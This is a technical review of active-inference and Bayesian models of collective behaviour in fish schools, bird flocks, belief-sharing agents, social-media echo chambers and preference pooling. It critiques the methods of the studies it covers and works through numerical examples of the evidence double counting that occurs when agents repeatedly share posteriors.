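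The paper's description of this as collective motion without built-in behavioural rules or goals seems too strong. The expected distance η serves as a goal, and according to the appendix, the modellers chose a linear model with Gaussian noise because it produces the familiar forces. With another kind of model, the forces might not be recognizable as attraction and repulsion. The derivation shows that a well-known set of forces can be read as inference under one particular model. Experiments would be needed to find out whether real fish have such a model, and Heins and colleagues propose estimating it from recorded behaviour.

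### Patterns of motion and the cost of high precision

In the main simulations, each fish divides its view into four sectors of 60 degrees, which leaves a blind area behind it, and tracks the average distance to neighbours within five units in each sector. The error in each sector pulls or pushes the fish along that sector's direction. Groups of 50 fish can travel together in one direction, mill around a common centre, or swarm without order. The milling example differs from the directed-travel example in the fish's beliefs about noise and in the noise itself, which is five times as strong in the sensed rate of change of distance.

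To study beliefs alone, Heins and colleagues varied two parts of the precision:

π = 2 Γ λ²

Γ is the overall precision the fish gives its senses, and λ is how smoothly it believes the sensory noise varies over time. Doubling Γ doubles the fish's response to an error, while doubling λ quadruples it. The researchers ran 500 trials for each combination of Γ and λ. As either quantity rose, groups went from travelling in one direction to milling. At still higher values they travelled in one direction again but often broke up. Groups with very low precision also broke up, so a group holds together best when its members trust their senses moderately.

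Heins and colleagues relate an individual's belief to the group's behaviour, but they don't identify what the group minimizes. Each fish moves to reduce its own free energy, which depends on where the others swim. The study measures how well the group stays together, turns and finds targets. It does not give the group a generative model or report whether the members' summed free energy falls.

All the fish have the same expectations, but a shared model doesn't guarantee agreement, as the example of two people with one umbrella showed. Suppose three fish swim in a line in a narrow channel, evenly spaced, and each expects an average distance of 1 to the other two. If the spacing is d, the average distance is d for the middle fish and 1.5d for each end fish. Each fish's score in the table is half its squared error.

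| Spacing | Each end fish | Middle fish | Summed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.73 | 0.004 | 0.037 | 0.045 |
| 0.67 | 0 | 0.056 | 0.056 |

The middle fish can't improve its score by moving between the other two, because any move toward one takes it equally far from the other. The end fish therefore determine the spacing, and they close up to 0.67, slightly past the joint minimum at 0.73. As they close from 0.73 to 0.67, they gain less than the middle fish loses. In open water the three could form a triangle with sides of length 1 and all have what they expect, so whether fish with identical models conflict can depend on the space they swim in.

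### Informed fish and fish that learn

A school can find a place that only some of its members know about. Heins and colleagues simulated this with groups of 30, in which a fraction of the fish also tracked their distance to a target and expected it to shrink to zero. A trial succeeded if the group came within 0.25 units of the target in 15 seconds without breaking up. Groups with a larger share of informed fish succeeded more often, which reproduces a result from earlier particle models.

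Success also depended on how much precision the fish gave to their neighbours relative to the target, and a middle range again worked best. When they gave their neighbours too much, the few informed fish had little influence, and when they gave too little, the group tended to split and only the informed fish arrived. Reaching the target doesn't in itself lower an uninformed fish's free energy, because its model contains no target. The researchers chose reaching the target as the group's standard of success, and only the informed fish share that standard.

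The precisions so far were fixed, but in another experiment the fish also adjusted λ to lower their free energy, more slowly than they updated their beliefs. Large errors in the sensed rate make λ fall and small errors make it rise, so a fish in a calm school becomes more sensitive. Taken literally, the rule printed in the appendix settles at a λ of three divided by the average squared error. But for fish that sense only distance and its rate of change, free energy is lowest when λ is one divided by the average squared error. The extra factor of three seems to come from a version of the derivation that includes acceleration. If the simulations used the printed rule, the learning fish were more sensitive than they would be if they minimized their free energy.

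Heins and colleagues let 200 groups of 50 fish settle, then ran copies of each settled group with learning on or off. In every copy they disturbed between 1 and 25 fish with artificial prediction errors that mimicked an object moving past. The learning groups turned further, and their response depended more strongly on how many fish had received the signal. The researchers conclude that learning makes the group more sensitive and lets it encode the size of a disturbance over a wider range.

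However, every condition included a disturbance, so we don't know how much a learning group would turn without one. A larger response isn't always better either, because a school that responds to this false signal would also respond to other false alarms. Whether the extra sensitivity helps depends on how often a sudden movement means a predator, and the simulation doesn't model that.

### What a flock holds that one bird does not

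Maisto, Nuzzi and Pezzulo (2025), in *What the flock knows that the birds do not*, look directly for evidence of a group agent. They simulate 100 birds on a 10-by-10 grid, one per cell, each facing one of four directions. A bird observes its neighbours in the surrounding eight cells, infers a heading from theirs and tends to adopt it. The likelihood in each bird's generative model includes the rules for aligning, avoiding collisions and staying together. Over a few steps, birds across large areas of the grid adopt the same heading.

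Maisto and colleagues claim that a Markov blanket forms around such an area. To find it, they count how often each pair of birds faces the same way over several steps and treat the counts as links in a network. They then use an eigenvector of the network to place every bird on a line, with two communities towards the ends. They assign the birds near the middle to the blanket and classify each as active or sensory depending on which community it has more links to.

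This is a reasonable way to divide a network, but it doesn't test for the statistical independence that defines a Markov blanket. The cut-off usually selects the 10 to 20% of birds closest to the middle of the line, so the procedure will find a boundary in almost any data. The labels "sensory" and "active" should refer to the direction of influence, which a count of matching headings doesn't measure.

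The other evidence comes from a predator that appears twice, for one step each time, at different random places. It appears first at step 5, while the birds are still fairly disordered, and again at step 35, when they have formed a large flock. Birds near the predator become stressed and flee in random directions, and the stress spreads to their neighbours. Alignment collapsed sooner after the second attack than after the first, although stress spread in the same way both times. Maisto and colleagues suggest that information may travel more efficiently through a flock.

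A simpler explanation is that the flock has more alignment to lose. Two birds with random headings match 25% of the time, so scattering a perfectly aligned pair lowers the chance of a match from 100% to 25%, while scattering an already random pair changes nothing. Early in the simulation, birds near the predator are barely aligned, and birds elsewhere are still lining up. The same wave of stress would therefore produce a faster collapse in the flock even if information travelled no better through it.

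### Information in pairs of birds

To measure the flock's information about the predator, Maisto and colleagues calculate how much the headings of two birds together reduce uncertainty about which quarter of the grid contained it. This quantity is called mutual information and is measured in bits. Partial information decomposition divides it into a part that either bird provides, a part that only one provides, and a part available only from both birds together, called synergy.

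Suppose a predator is on the left or the right with equal probability. Bird A faces north or south at random, also with equal probability. Bird B copies A if the predator is on the left and does the opposite if it is on the right. Either heading alone reveals nothing about the predator, but the two together reveal its position exactly. The pair therefore carries one bit of information about the predator's position, and all of that information is synergistic.

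Maisto and colleagues calculate the parts as follows:

redundancy = min( I_A , I_B )

synergy = I_AB − max( I_A , I_B )

Here I_A and I_B are the information from each bird alone, and I_AB is the information from both. These formulas can report redundancy and synergy where neither exists. If A's heading showed whether the predator was in the north or south, and B's showed whether it was in the east or west, each would provide one bit and the pair two. The formulas would report one bit of redundancy and one of synergy, although the birds provide different facts and either heading is useful without the other. This matters little here, because the headings of single birds carried no detectable information about the predator.

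Chance is a more serious concern, because with 16 possible pairs of headings, four quarters and 1,000 runs, random variation alone would produce about 0.03 bits of apparent joint information. Maisto and colleagues therefore shuffled the predator's positions 500 times and compared the real results with the shuffled ones. Averaged over all 4,950 pairs of birds, only synergy about the second predator rose above the chance range. Synergy was detectable after each attack for adjacent birds, only after the second for birds three or five cells apart, and after neither for birds seven cells apart.

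This synergy probably arises because the predator disrupts the flock's alignment. The flock's direction varies from run to run, so one bird's heading gives no clue to where the predator was, but a mismatch between two birds does, because nearly all the others match. Wheat bent by the wind carries the same kind of information. Someone who doesn't know which way the wind bent it can't tell from one stalk where a person has walked, but might be able to from two stalks that point in different directions. Few people would conclude that the wheat knows where the person walked, so this kind of synergy doesn't by itself show that a flock knows where the predator was.

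A bird sees only the cells next to its own, so no bird can see both members of a pair that are three or five cells apart. This supports the claim that the information about the predator's position is not available to individual birds. The flock doesn't appear to use it either, since stressed birds flee at random regardless of where the predator is. An analyst with records of many runs can decode the predator's position, but the simulation doesn't require the birds or the flock to do so.

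The measure has an advantage over fitting a model to the group, as Waade and colleagues did with their voters, because it needs no assumption about what the group believes or prefers. Researchers therefore can't mistake a badly chosen model for a finding. The measure can show when the members' joint state contains information about the surroundings and how far that information extends, but not whether the flock holds an accurate belief or chooses its movements to suit that belief. Maisto and colleagues say that the flock's model is implicit in the birds and their interactions, but they don't write it down. Without an explicit model, the flock has no group-level free energy to compare with the free energies of the birds.

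### A belief ascribed to the school

Heins, working alone, provides the kind of model the flock study lacks. He starts from a simulation that Berdahl and colleagues published in 2013 to explain how golden shiners find shade. These small fish prefer dim water, and a school can follow a moving patch of shade. The simulated fish only adjust their speed to the light and follow their neighbours. Fish on the darker side slow down while the rest keep going, so the school turns towards the dark, as a rowing boat turns towards the side with weaker strokes.

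The speeds contain information about the gradient. Let θ be the direction and steepness with which darkness increases. For two fish at positions x_i and x_j with speeds v_i and v_j,

v_i − v_j ≈ κ θ · (x_i − x_j) + (ε_i − ε_j)

where κ is how much speed changes with darkness, a negative number, and the ε's are departures from this straight-line relation. Suppose κ is −10. One fish is 5 units east of another and swims 1 unit slower, so darkness increases by 0.02 for each unit travelled east. This pair reveals nothing about north and south. A third fish, 5 units north of the western one and 2 units slower than it, adds an increase of 0.04 per unit northward. The three together place the dark water roughly north-north-east.

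Heins applies this idea to larger groups by covering the school with four overlapping circular patches, one at the centre, one ahead and one on each side. Within a patch, he compares fish only with others that belong to the same connected cluster. Nearby fish swim through the same small irregularities in the light, so he also treats their departures from the straight line as correlated. Each patch p gives an estimate μ_p with a precision Λ_p, and the school's belief combines them:

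Λ = Λ₀ + Σ Λ_p

μ = Λ⁻¹ Σ Λ_p μ_p

where Λ₀ is a weak prior. Each estimate counts in proportion to its precision, as the predicted and measured temperatures did earlier. The pooling assumes that the patches share one gradient and bring separate evidence. Neither is quite true, because the light field curves and some fish belong to more than one patch, which counts their evidence twice.

### How well the belief fits

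The simulation contains a true gradient, so Heins could check the school's estimate against it. He measured agreement by the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The school's average cosine was 0.97 with 64 fish and 0.54 with 256, equivalent to errors of about 14 and 57 degrees. Much of the decline occurs because a large school spans water with several different gradients, while the comparison uses only the gradient at the school's centre. Within individual patches, the average cosine stayed between 0.76 and 0.96 for all school sizes.

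Heins tested whether the estimates carry information about the gradient by shuffling speeds among fish in the same cluster without changing their positions. With 64 fish, the school's cosine fell from 0.97 to 0.01, so the estimate depends on which fish swims at which speed. This doesn't show that the school uses the estimate. Speed depends directly on light in the simulation, so an analyst could get the same kind of estimate from a set of drifting light meters that don't interact at all.

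The estimates are overconfident. If a belief's variance is correct, its squared error should equal that variance on average. For patches in schools of 128 fish, the squared error was 2.98 times the variance, so typical errors were about 1.7 times as large as they should have been. The pooled belief can be much worse. In a separate check with 64 fish, the region that should contain the true gradient 95% of the time contained it only 47% of the time. Assigning each fish to a single patch raised this to 53%, so most of the overconfidence is not caused by fish belonging to more than one patch.

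Heins writes that uncertainty that doesn't track error would count against his account. By that standard, his results give much better support for a claim about the direction the school has inferred than for a claim about a full Bayesian posterior. The difference matters for free energy because a belief with the right centre but far too little variance can still diverge greatly from the exact posterior.

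To connect the belief to movement, Heins predicts the school's next heading by combining the inferred gradient with the school's current heading. Under certain conditions, the gradient part has the same form as a step that minimizes expected free energy for a school that prefers the dark, but he hasn't checked whether the simulations meet those conditions. The predicted headings matched the actual movement better in small schools than in larger ones.

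Larger schools were nonetheless better at staying in the dark. Heins measured how much darkness the average fish encountered, relative to an unrelated light field. This ratio rose by about 0.085 each time the school doubled in size. The rise disappeared when he scored the same paths against a light field the fish had never swum in, so it depended on the light. It was weaker when he switched off alignment and attraction, so it also depended partly on interactions between the fish.

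A fitted line relates this ratio to how well the predicted headings match the true gradient, and it accounts for about 90% of the variation between school sizes. That figure should be treated with caution, because the line has two adjustable coefficients and there are only seven school sizes. Heins fitted the coefficients on half of the runs and calculated the 90% on the other half, but he also used that second half to choose among 20 versions of the belief model, scoring them partly on this fit. The predicted headings also include the school's previous direction, so a school already swimming towards the dark would tend to get a good prediction whatever its inferred gradient. Heins says that new simulations with every setting fixed would be an independent test. He has proposed the commuting test for the school but has not yet carried it out.

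### Inference at one level without the other

| Group | What each member infers | Generative model for the group | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise-minimizing fish | Distances to neighbours | None | Cohesion, movement, target finding, response to disturbance |
| Flock with a predator | A heading and whether there is danger | None written down | Alignment and information in pairs of headings |
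| Light-following school | Nothing, as simulated | Darkness gradient and collective heading | Accuracy of the ascribed belief and its relation to movement |

The surprise-minimizing fish make inferences, but nobody has shown that their school does. The light-following fish have no beliefs about the gradient, yet a belief that is accurate in direction can be ascribed to their school. Inference by the members is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for usefully describing the group as inferring. The school-level method can't simply be applied to the surprise-minimizing fish, because they all aim to swim at the same speed and Heins reads the gradient from differences in speed.

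Whether the light-following fish infer anything also depends partly on how we describe them. They follow rules of attraction, repulsion and alignment, and we earlier rewrote forces of this kind as prediction errors. We could therefore describe their social behaviour as inference about distances and angles. The fish would still have no beliefs about which direction is dark, so they would still differ from the school in what they represent.

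If each fish preferred the dark, its interests and the school's would align on average, since larger schools spend more time in darker water. But the school's estimate of which way is darker depends on some fish being in brighter water than others, which leaves those fish slightly worse off. If every fish could go straight to the darkest spot and stay there, no speed differences would remain to steer the school.

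People can play a similar part in a group's inference. In *Bayesian collective learning emerges from heuristic social learning*, Krafft and colleagues (2021) studied an online trading platform whose users can copy each other's trades. They propose that people notice traders in proportion to their popularity, then decide whether to copy them by looking at recent performance. Popularity acts as a prior and performance as evidence. For example, say 60% of users copy trader A and 40% copy trader B, and the latest results are twice as probable if B is the better trader. If users who notice B are twice as likely to copy as those who notice A, B gets 57% of the new copies, which is also the probability Bayes' rule gives that B is the better trader. Heins places this work among studies that typically give each individual a reduced version of the group's probability model. His fish have no such reduced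 version.

The traders also differ from the fish in having money at stake. The population represents a 57% probability that B is the better trader only if 43% of users copy A, who is less likely to be better. A user who cared only about the next return would copy B. If every user did so, the popularity figures would imply a certainty that the evidence doesn't support, and no one would be following A if the evidence turned out to be misleading.

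## Agents that share beliefs: pooled evidence and double counting

The traders revealed their opinions only by choosing whom to copy. A group can pool its evidence more directly if its members state what they believe and how sure they are. In *Federated inference and belief sharing*, Friston, Parr and colleagues (2024) simulate agents that do this. Each agent sees part of a scene, broadcasts its beliefs about the whole scene, and treats the others' broadcasts as further observations.

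### Three lookouts

The agents sit back to back, like birds watching for a predator. A visitor occupies one of nine locations around them and either stands still or circles them. Each agent can see about a third of the horizon and can glance left or right to see more. No agent senses motion directly, and an agent can tell friend from foe only when the visitor is close.

All three have the same generative model of the visitor's location, distance and friendliness. They also share a code for reporting these, with a separate channel for each. A call conveys a whole probability distribution, so an unsure agent is in effect quiet. Each agent hears the others but not itself.

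In the reported episode, the visitor starts in front of the first agent and moves clockwise for eight steps. Without communication, the third agent doesn't locate the visitor until it sees it on the fifth step. With communication, it has located the visitor by the third step. Communication also lowers the agents' free energies, most clearly the third agent's, except on the third step, when it slightly raises the free energy of the first agent, which has the best view. Friston and colleagues attribute this to distraction by the other two agents.

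Some of the drop in free energy may come from the calls being more predictable. The researchers silenced the agents by making them treat the calls as uninformative, which changes their generative models. An agent that considers all nine location calls equally likely has a surprise of ln 9, or about 2.2, at each call, whereas an agent that knows the code can often predict them. The third agent's earlier fix on the visitor is therefore better evidence that communication helped.

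Waade and colleagues note that this group's inside and blanket are not easily separated. The study instead uses a joint free energy over the agents as the group quantity, and Friston and colleagues show that their pooling formula minimizes it. They add that the group may not be at a minimum of the joint free energy even when each agent has settled at a minimum of its own.

### Learning the code

The lookouts need to know what the calls mean. In a second set of simulations, a "child" sees and hears the same things as one of the lookouts but starts with no idea how calls relate to locations. It counts how often it hears each call while believing the world is in a given state, and old counts fade so that roughly the last 32 experiences dominate. After 32 episodes of 16 steps, the child has learned the code almost completely. The researchers then replaced all three lookouts, one by one, with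 such children, and the resulting code was nearly the same as at the start.

Three agents that all begin without a code can also develop one. Their codes converged over 512 episodes and were nearly identical by about episode 128. The words differed from those in the earlier simulations, and two neighbouring locations ended up sharing a word.

Part of this result is built into the agents' priors, which lead them to expect an informative code and so to favour updates that make the link between calls and states more precise. They still have to settle on the same code, which they do by adapting to one another, much like players of the naming game. Agents that reinforce each other's guesses about a predator can all end up wrong, but this can't happen with guesses about words, because a word has no correct meaning apart from the one its users give it.

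An agent can also learn to interpret what it sees from the beliefs that others share. When the researchers removed one agent's model of its visual input but let it hear the other two, it caught up with them after about 64 episodes. An agent that couldn't hear the others was still making poor inferences after 512 episodes. Since the learning agent uses the others' reports as labels for what it sees, it would presumably learn their mistakes just as quickly.

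### When pooling is exact

If two agents have observations o₁ and o₂ that are independent given the state s, Bayes' rule combines them as

p(s | o₁, o₂) ∝ p(s) p(o₁ | s) p(o₂ | s)

When agents pool their beliefs, they should count the prior once and each piece of evidence once. Suppose a fox comes on one night in ten, which makes the prior odds 1 to 9. Two lookouts each hear a different noise that is three times as likely when there is a fox as when there isn't. Each lookout alone should put the odds at 1 to 3 (25%), and the two together should put them at 1 to 1 (50%).

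If they multiply their conclusions instead, they get odds of 1 to 9, as if neither had heard anything. Each conclusion already includes the prior, so multiplying them counts the rarity of foxes twice. In this case, the extra prior exactly cancels the evidence from the two noises. To get the right answer, they must either send only the evidence or divide out the extra prior.

They must also have separate evidence. If both heard the same noise, the right probability would still be 25%, and multiplying the evidence would wrongly count it twice. They also need a common model, so that they report on the same hidden state and interpret a noise in the same way. Pooling is exact when the agents share a model, their evidence is independent, and their messages contain only new evidence.

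The lookouts in the simulation share a model, but their messages contain their priors as well as new evidence. In the pooling formula that Friston and colleagues give, each agent adds all of these together, so three agents with the same prior of 2 to 1 and no observations would conclude that the odds are 8 to 1. The researchers acknowledge that this differs from ordinary Bayesian updating and compare the consensus to a "hive mind". With flat priors the formula gives the right answer on the first step, but by the next step each agent's prior includes what the others have already told it, so the formula counts that evidence again.

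### The same clue, counted again

Two agents start at even odds on a hypothesis, and each has an independent clue that favours it by 2 to 1. They share their odds and multiply them, which gives the correct pooled odds of 4 to 1. If they do this again, each multiplies its own 4 to 1 by the other's 4 to 1 and gets 16 to 1. A third exchange takes them to 256 to 1, although they have learned nothing new since the first.

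Suppose each agent's model treats a report of 4 to 1 as a new witness who is right four times out of five, and treats other reports the same way. The agent's belief is then the exact posterior under its model, so its free energy equals its surprise at the message. If the clues are right two thirds of the time, the hypothesis is true in 80% of cases where both clues favour it. The last column uses that figure to give the agents' average surprise when they learn the truth.

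| Exchanges | Odds | Stated probability | Surprise at latest message | Average surprise at the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 to 1 | 67% | – | 0.54 |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 16 to 1 | 94% | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 256 to 1 | 99.6% | 0.12 | 1.11 |

Each message surprises the agents less than the one before, so the conversation keeps improving by each agent's own model. Judged by accuracy about the world, they should have stopped after one exchange. Both agents' free energies fall, and so does the sum, so these measures don't conflict, but the group still becomes badly miscalibrated. The belief that Heins ascribed to his fish school was also overconfident, though overlapping evidence explained only a little of the overconfidence.

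Friston and colleagues say that preventing agents from hearing themselves stops them from double counting their own beliefs. That prevents direct double counting, but the two agents in the table don't hear themselves either, and each still gets its own clue back inside the other's report. The published episode wouldn't expose this problem, because the first agent saw the visitor from the start and repetition pushed the others towards the correct answer.

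Two agents can avoid double counting by keeping track of what they have already shared. After the first exchange, both know that they share odds of 4 to 1, so each divides those odds out of its belief and has nothing new to send. In a larger group, a clue can return to its sender through other agents, so the agents would need to label each clue with its source.

### Searching for an object

*Belief sharing* (Çatal, Van de Maele and colleagues, 2024) shows the same failure in simulated searches. Agents move through a network of locations to find a stationary object. An agent at the object's location sees it 80% of the time, and an agent elsewhere has a false sighting 20% of the time. The agents report their full posteriors to one another, as the lookouts do.

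In one simulation, two agents begin with a slight suspicion that the object is at location 11 or 13. The researchers restrict the agents' movement so that they can't gather more evidence. The agents still become more confident with each exchange, which Çatal and colleagues call an echo chamber.

In another simulation, four agents begin with a strong, mistaken belief that the object is at location 1. They are free to move, and all of them eventually visit location 1, but they can't rule it out. The researchers call this self-doubt, because the others' messages override each agent's own observations.

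Double counting can far outweigh an agent's own evidence. Suppose four agents each start at 99 to 1 in favour of location 1. An agent that goes there and sees nothing should divide its odds by four, which leaves about 25 to 1. If it then multiplies in the posteriors of its three colleagues, who are still at 99 to 1, its odds rise to about 24 million to 1. If the agents shared only their evidence, and each looked once and saw nothing, the odds would fall to 99 to 256, a probability of 28%.

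As a remedy, Çatal and colleagues propose sharing evidence. An agent tells another where it is and whether it sees the object, and the receiver updates as if it had made the observation itself. With this change, neither failure recurred under the same starting conditions.

Overall, however, agents that shared evidence found the object about as often as agents that shared posteriors. The researchers tried every combination of starting positions and object locations five times, and both kinds of agent did better than agents that didn't communicate. Perhaps few of those trials began with a shared mistake. A trial also counts as a success when either of the two agents finds the object, and there is no penalty for overconfidence.

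Sharing only evidence has a drawback too. Other agents receive an agent's latest observation but not its prior, which may contain years of useful experience. The method also assumes that every agent is honest, and Çatal and colleagues leave dishonest agents to later work.

*Contagious Misinterpretations* (2026) examines agents that share their rules for interpreting data as well as their beliefs. When the right interpretation differs between communities, sharing the rules can lead every agent to a false conclusion in cases where sharing beliefs alone would have led them all to the truth. Sharing rules therefore helps only if they suit the evidence each member receives.

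### Choosing whom to read

Unlike the searchers, who hear everyone, people on social media choose whom to read. *Epistemic Communities under Active Inference* (Albarracin, Demekas and colleagues, 2022) models this with groups of 15 agents and two rival ideas. At each step, an agent posts one of two hashtags, depending on which idea it believes, and reads one neighbour's post. It also tracks what it thinks each neighbour believes.

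Each agent assumes that posts are more reliable when their author believes the true idea. By the paper's formula, a neighbour's hashtag normally matches its belief 73% of the time, but if that belief is true, this rises to about 80% at the weakest bias tested and 98% at the strongest. An agent that favours one idea therefore expects to learn most from neighbours that favour it too, so curiosity leads it to read their posts, which produces confirmation bias.

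Much of an agent's confidence can then come from repetition. Suppose an agent with the strongest bias is certain that a neighbour believes the first idea. Each time the neighbour posts the matching hashtag, the agent's odds for that idea go up by a factor of about 1.35, so ten posts multiply them by about 20, even if the neighbour has learned nothing between posts. This is double counting again, but with agents exchanging hashtags instead of posteriors.

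Albarracin and colleagues ran each combination of settings 100 times, for 100 steps each. They measured polarization as the gap between the highest and lowest probabilities that agents gave to the first idea. In sparse networks, groups often polarized at every level of bias. Denser networks usually reached consensus, but with a strong enough bias, most runs polarized even when any two agents had an 80% chance of being neighbours.

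Groups polarized more often when agents had a stronger habit of reading those they had read before, at both low and high levels of bias. Agents who thought their neighbours were fickle polarized more when bias was weaker, and when it was stronger this belief made no clear difference. The researchers had expected these agents to polarize less because they would keep checking on everyone.

These results suggest that a group can reduce polarization by connecting more of its members. They don't show that this would make the group more accurate, because the model contains no fact about which idea is true. The agents get all their evidence from each other. If all 15 became certain of the same idea, the polarization score would be close to zero, but their certainty would still have no support from outside the group.

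Madsen, Bailey and Pilditch (2018), in *Large networks of rational agents form persistent echo chambers*, found that echo chambers can form even without the bias, among Bayesian agents that make no errors, and that larger networks make them more likely. Truthful broadcasts to the whole network reduced the effect but didn't remove it, and they worked better on agents that had joined recently.

### Averaging opinions and preferences

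So far the agents have disagreed only about facts. When they want different things, there may be no correct answer for evidence to reveal, and the group needs a rule for combining preferences. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, analyse two such rules. They study whether a neural network can be a coalition of smaller agents, but their mathematics applies to any group. As in active inference, they model each agent as a probability distribution over outcomes that represents both its expectations and its preferences.

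The rules combine the members' distributions P_i using weights β_i that add up to one:

linear pool: P(o) = Σ β_i P_i(o)

logarithmic pool: P(o) = (1/Z) Π P_i(o)^β_i

The linear pool is a weighted average of the members' probabilities. The logarithmic pool raises each member's probability to the power of that member's weight, multiplies the results, and divides by Z so that the pooled probabilities add up to one. An outcome that one member considers nearly impossible gets a much lower probability in the logarithmic pool than in the linear pool.

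Neither rule suits the two agents with independent clues. Each agent has odds of 2 to 1, and with equal weights both rules leave the group at 2 to 1 however often the agents pool their beliefs. This prevents an echo chamber, but it also ignores the stronger evidence that two independent clues provide.

The rules are more useful for preferences. Suppose two friends are choosing between curry, pizza and sushi. The first friend assigns these dishes probabilities of 10%, 89% and 1%, and the second assigns them 1%, 89% and 10%. The last column gives each friend's average surprise under their own preferences.

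| How they choose | Curry | Pizza | Sushi | Each friend's average surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First friend alone | 10% | 89% | 1% | 0.38 |
| Second friend alone | 1% | 89% | 10% | 0.38 |
| Linear pool | 5.5% | 89% | 5.5% | 0.48 |
| Logarithmic pool | 3.3% | 93.4% | 3.3% | 0.34 |

The first two rows show the surprise of the friend who is choosing. Both friends do better under the logarithmic pool than alone, because the pool moves probability from the dishes they disagree about to the one they both like.

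### When every member gains

Lee and colleagues say that a member gains if outcomes drawn from the pooled distribution surprise it less, on average, than outcomes drawn from its own distribution. An outcome's surprise is its negative log-probability under the member's own distribution. They assume that there are finitely many outcomes and that every member gives each one a nonzero probability. Their results depend on the pooling rule and the number of outcomes.

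When two members have different distributions over two outcomes, at least one of them loses under logarithmic pooling, whatever their positive weights. This is because the pooled distribution always lies between theirs. If they favour the same outcome, the member that favours it more strongly gets less of it than it would alone, and if they favour different outcomes, both lose.

Lee and colleagues prove that with three or more outcomes, there are groups of any size in which logarithmic pooling makes every member strictly better off, as it does for the two friends. They also show that in other groups no choice of positive weights benefits everyone.

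Under linear pooling, one member can gain only if another loses, however many outcomes there are. This is because the weighted sum of the members' gains equals minus the average divergence between pairs of members, so the sum is never positive. Lee and colleagues compare linear pooling to choosing a dictator at random, much as the voting group did when it drew one ballot from a hat.

The number of outcomes matters less than the members' preferences. If the first friend gave curry 89%, sushi 1% and pizza 10%, and the second gave sushi 89%, curry 1% and pizza 10%, each would need their favourite about 88% of the time to do as well as they do alone, and no rule could give both of them that.

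The standard for a gain is also lenient, because it assumes that a member choosing alone picks at random according to its own distribution. The first friend, for example, eats sushi once in a hundred meals. If both friends ate pizza every time, which neither needs the other's help to do, each would have an average surprise of 0.12, much lower than under the pool. Lee and colleagues' formula for the gain implies that everyone can gain only if the pool is less random than every member. Part of the benefit of joining such a group may therefore come from choosing more consistently, which a member could also do alone.

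### A group model that tracks the sum

Logarithmic pooling has another property that matters for agreement between levels. Taking logarithms of the formula gives

−ln P(o) = Σ β_i (−ln P_i(o)) + ln Z

If we use the pool as the group's generative model, the left side is the group's surprise at an outcome and the sum on the right is the members' weighted surprise. Since ln Z is the same for every outcome, switching to an outcome that lowers the weighted surprise lowers the group's surprise by the same amount. With equal weights, the group's surprise ranks outcomes in the same order as the members' summed surprise, because we chose a group model that guarantees it.

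In the heated room, pooling the two occupants' preferences gives a model centred on 20 degrees, the joint minimum, whereas the visitor's fitted model was centred on 22. Comparing the two models would show how far the room's behaviour departs from an equal compromise. Even with the pooled model, warming the room from 18 to 20 degrees lowers the group's surprise but raises that of the person who prefers 18.

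Lee and colleagues note that when a composite agent benefits from joining a larger group, its parts may not. Suppose the two friends who like pizza act as one agent and pool their preferences, with equal weight, with a third person who gives curry 11%, pizza 89% and sushi 0.01%. The larger group almost never has sushi and has curry about 6% of the time. The third person's average surprise falls from 0.35 to 0.26, and that of the pair, judged by its pooled preferences, falls from 0.29 to 0.28. But the second friend, who likes sushi better than curry, now has an average surprise of 0.40, compared with 0.34 in the pair and 0.38 alone.

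## Searchers with their own goals and a group goal

The pooling rules combined fixed preferences. Members might also come to agree by learning from each other's behaviour or by dropping goals that the others don't share. Rafael Kaufmann, Pranav Gupta and Jacob Taylor simulate both in *An active inference model of collective intelligence*. They conclude that members' social abilities can align the individual and group levels without outside incentives.

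### Two agents on a ring

Two agents, A and B, move around a ring of 60 cells. At each step, an agent can move one cell in either direction or stay put. Each agent has two equally preferred targets, one private and one shared with the other agent. In the arrangement plotted in the paper, A's private target is at cell 15, the shared target is at cell 30 and B's private target is at cell 45. Both agents can occupy the same cell, and reaching a target doesn't use it up.

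An agent knows where it wants to be but not where it is. Its only clue from the environment is whether it detects a chemical signal, which is most likely in one central region. Agent A detects the signal there 99% of the time and agent B only 5%. Detecting it doubles the odds that an agent is at the centre rather than in a cell where signals are half as common, but B rarely detects it. Not detecting it divides those odds by about 50 for A and by only 1.03 for B, so B learns very little about where it is.

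Each agent can also see exactly how far away its partner is and which way the partner last moved. It picks the move that should bring its beliefs about its position closest to its desired positions, then updates those beliefs to fit what it senses.

### Reading a partner and dropping a goal

The baseline agents ignore each other. In the second version, B has theory of mind, which usually means the ability to infer others' beliefs and intentions from their actions. Kaufmann and colleagues chose this ability partly because, in an analysis of 1,356 human groups, social perceptiveness strongly predicted how well a group performed across tasks.

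B's version is narrower than the usual one. B already knows A's targets and assumes A moves towards them and tends to stay once it arrives. If A stops, B infers A is probably at a target. Since B can see how far away A is, it can then work out its own position. B doesn't consider whether A might be lost.

Suppose A has stopped and B is 10 cells further clockwise. A could be at 15 or 30, so B is probably at 25 or 40. In either case, B can reach one of its own targets by moving 5 cells clockwise. But if A is at the shared target, this move takes B to its private target instead of joining A.

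A parameter called alterity limits how much B relies on A. B's alterity is 0.2, so even if B were completely certain what A's behaviour implies, the odds of one cell over another would rise by a factor of only 16 per step. The limit is needed because B's beliefs about the two positions support each other, so B can become certain of a wrong position. Agents that share beliefs can make a similar error by counting the same clue twice. A's alterity is zero because B's wandering would only mislead it.

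The third version replaces theory of mind with goal alignment, which changes what the agents want:

desired positions = shared target + (1 − γ) × private target

Kaufmann and colleagues set γ to 1, which removes the private targets. The fourth version combines goal alignment with B's theory of mind. If A now stops 10 cells anticlockwise of B, A must be at 30, so B is at 40 and should move back 10 cells. Goal alignment therefore also makes A's behaviour easier to interpret.

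### What the group minimizes

The paper measures an individual's performance by how quickly and how closely it approaches the nearest of its own targets. The group-level measure applies to a large set of identical pairs that never interact, each on its own ring. In the preprint, this set was closed off. The published version treats the food positions as the group's sensory states but does not define the group's actions.

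The group's free energy is the divergence between the agents' actual positions and a bell curve centred on the food. The food here is presumably the shared target, since Kaufmann and colleagues call that target the "system goal". If so, an agent at its private target does perfectly well by its own standard but badly by the group's.

The next table shows this for a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 cells, when each agent still wants both of its targets.

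| Final positions | Average distance to an agent's nearest target | Group-level free energy |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread around the ring | 9.4 | 4.4 |
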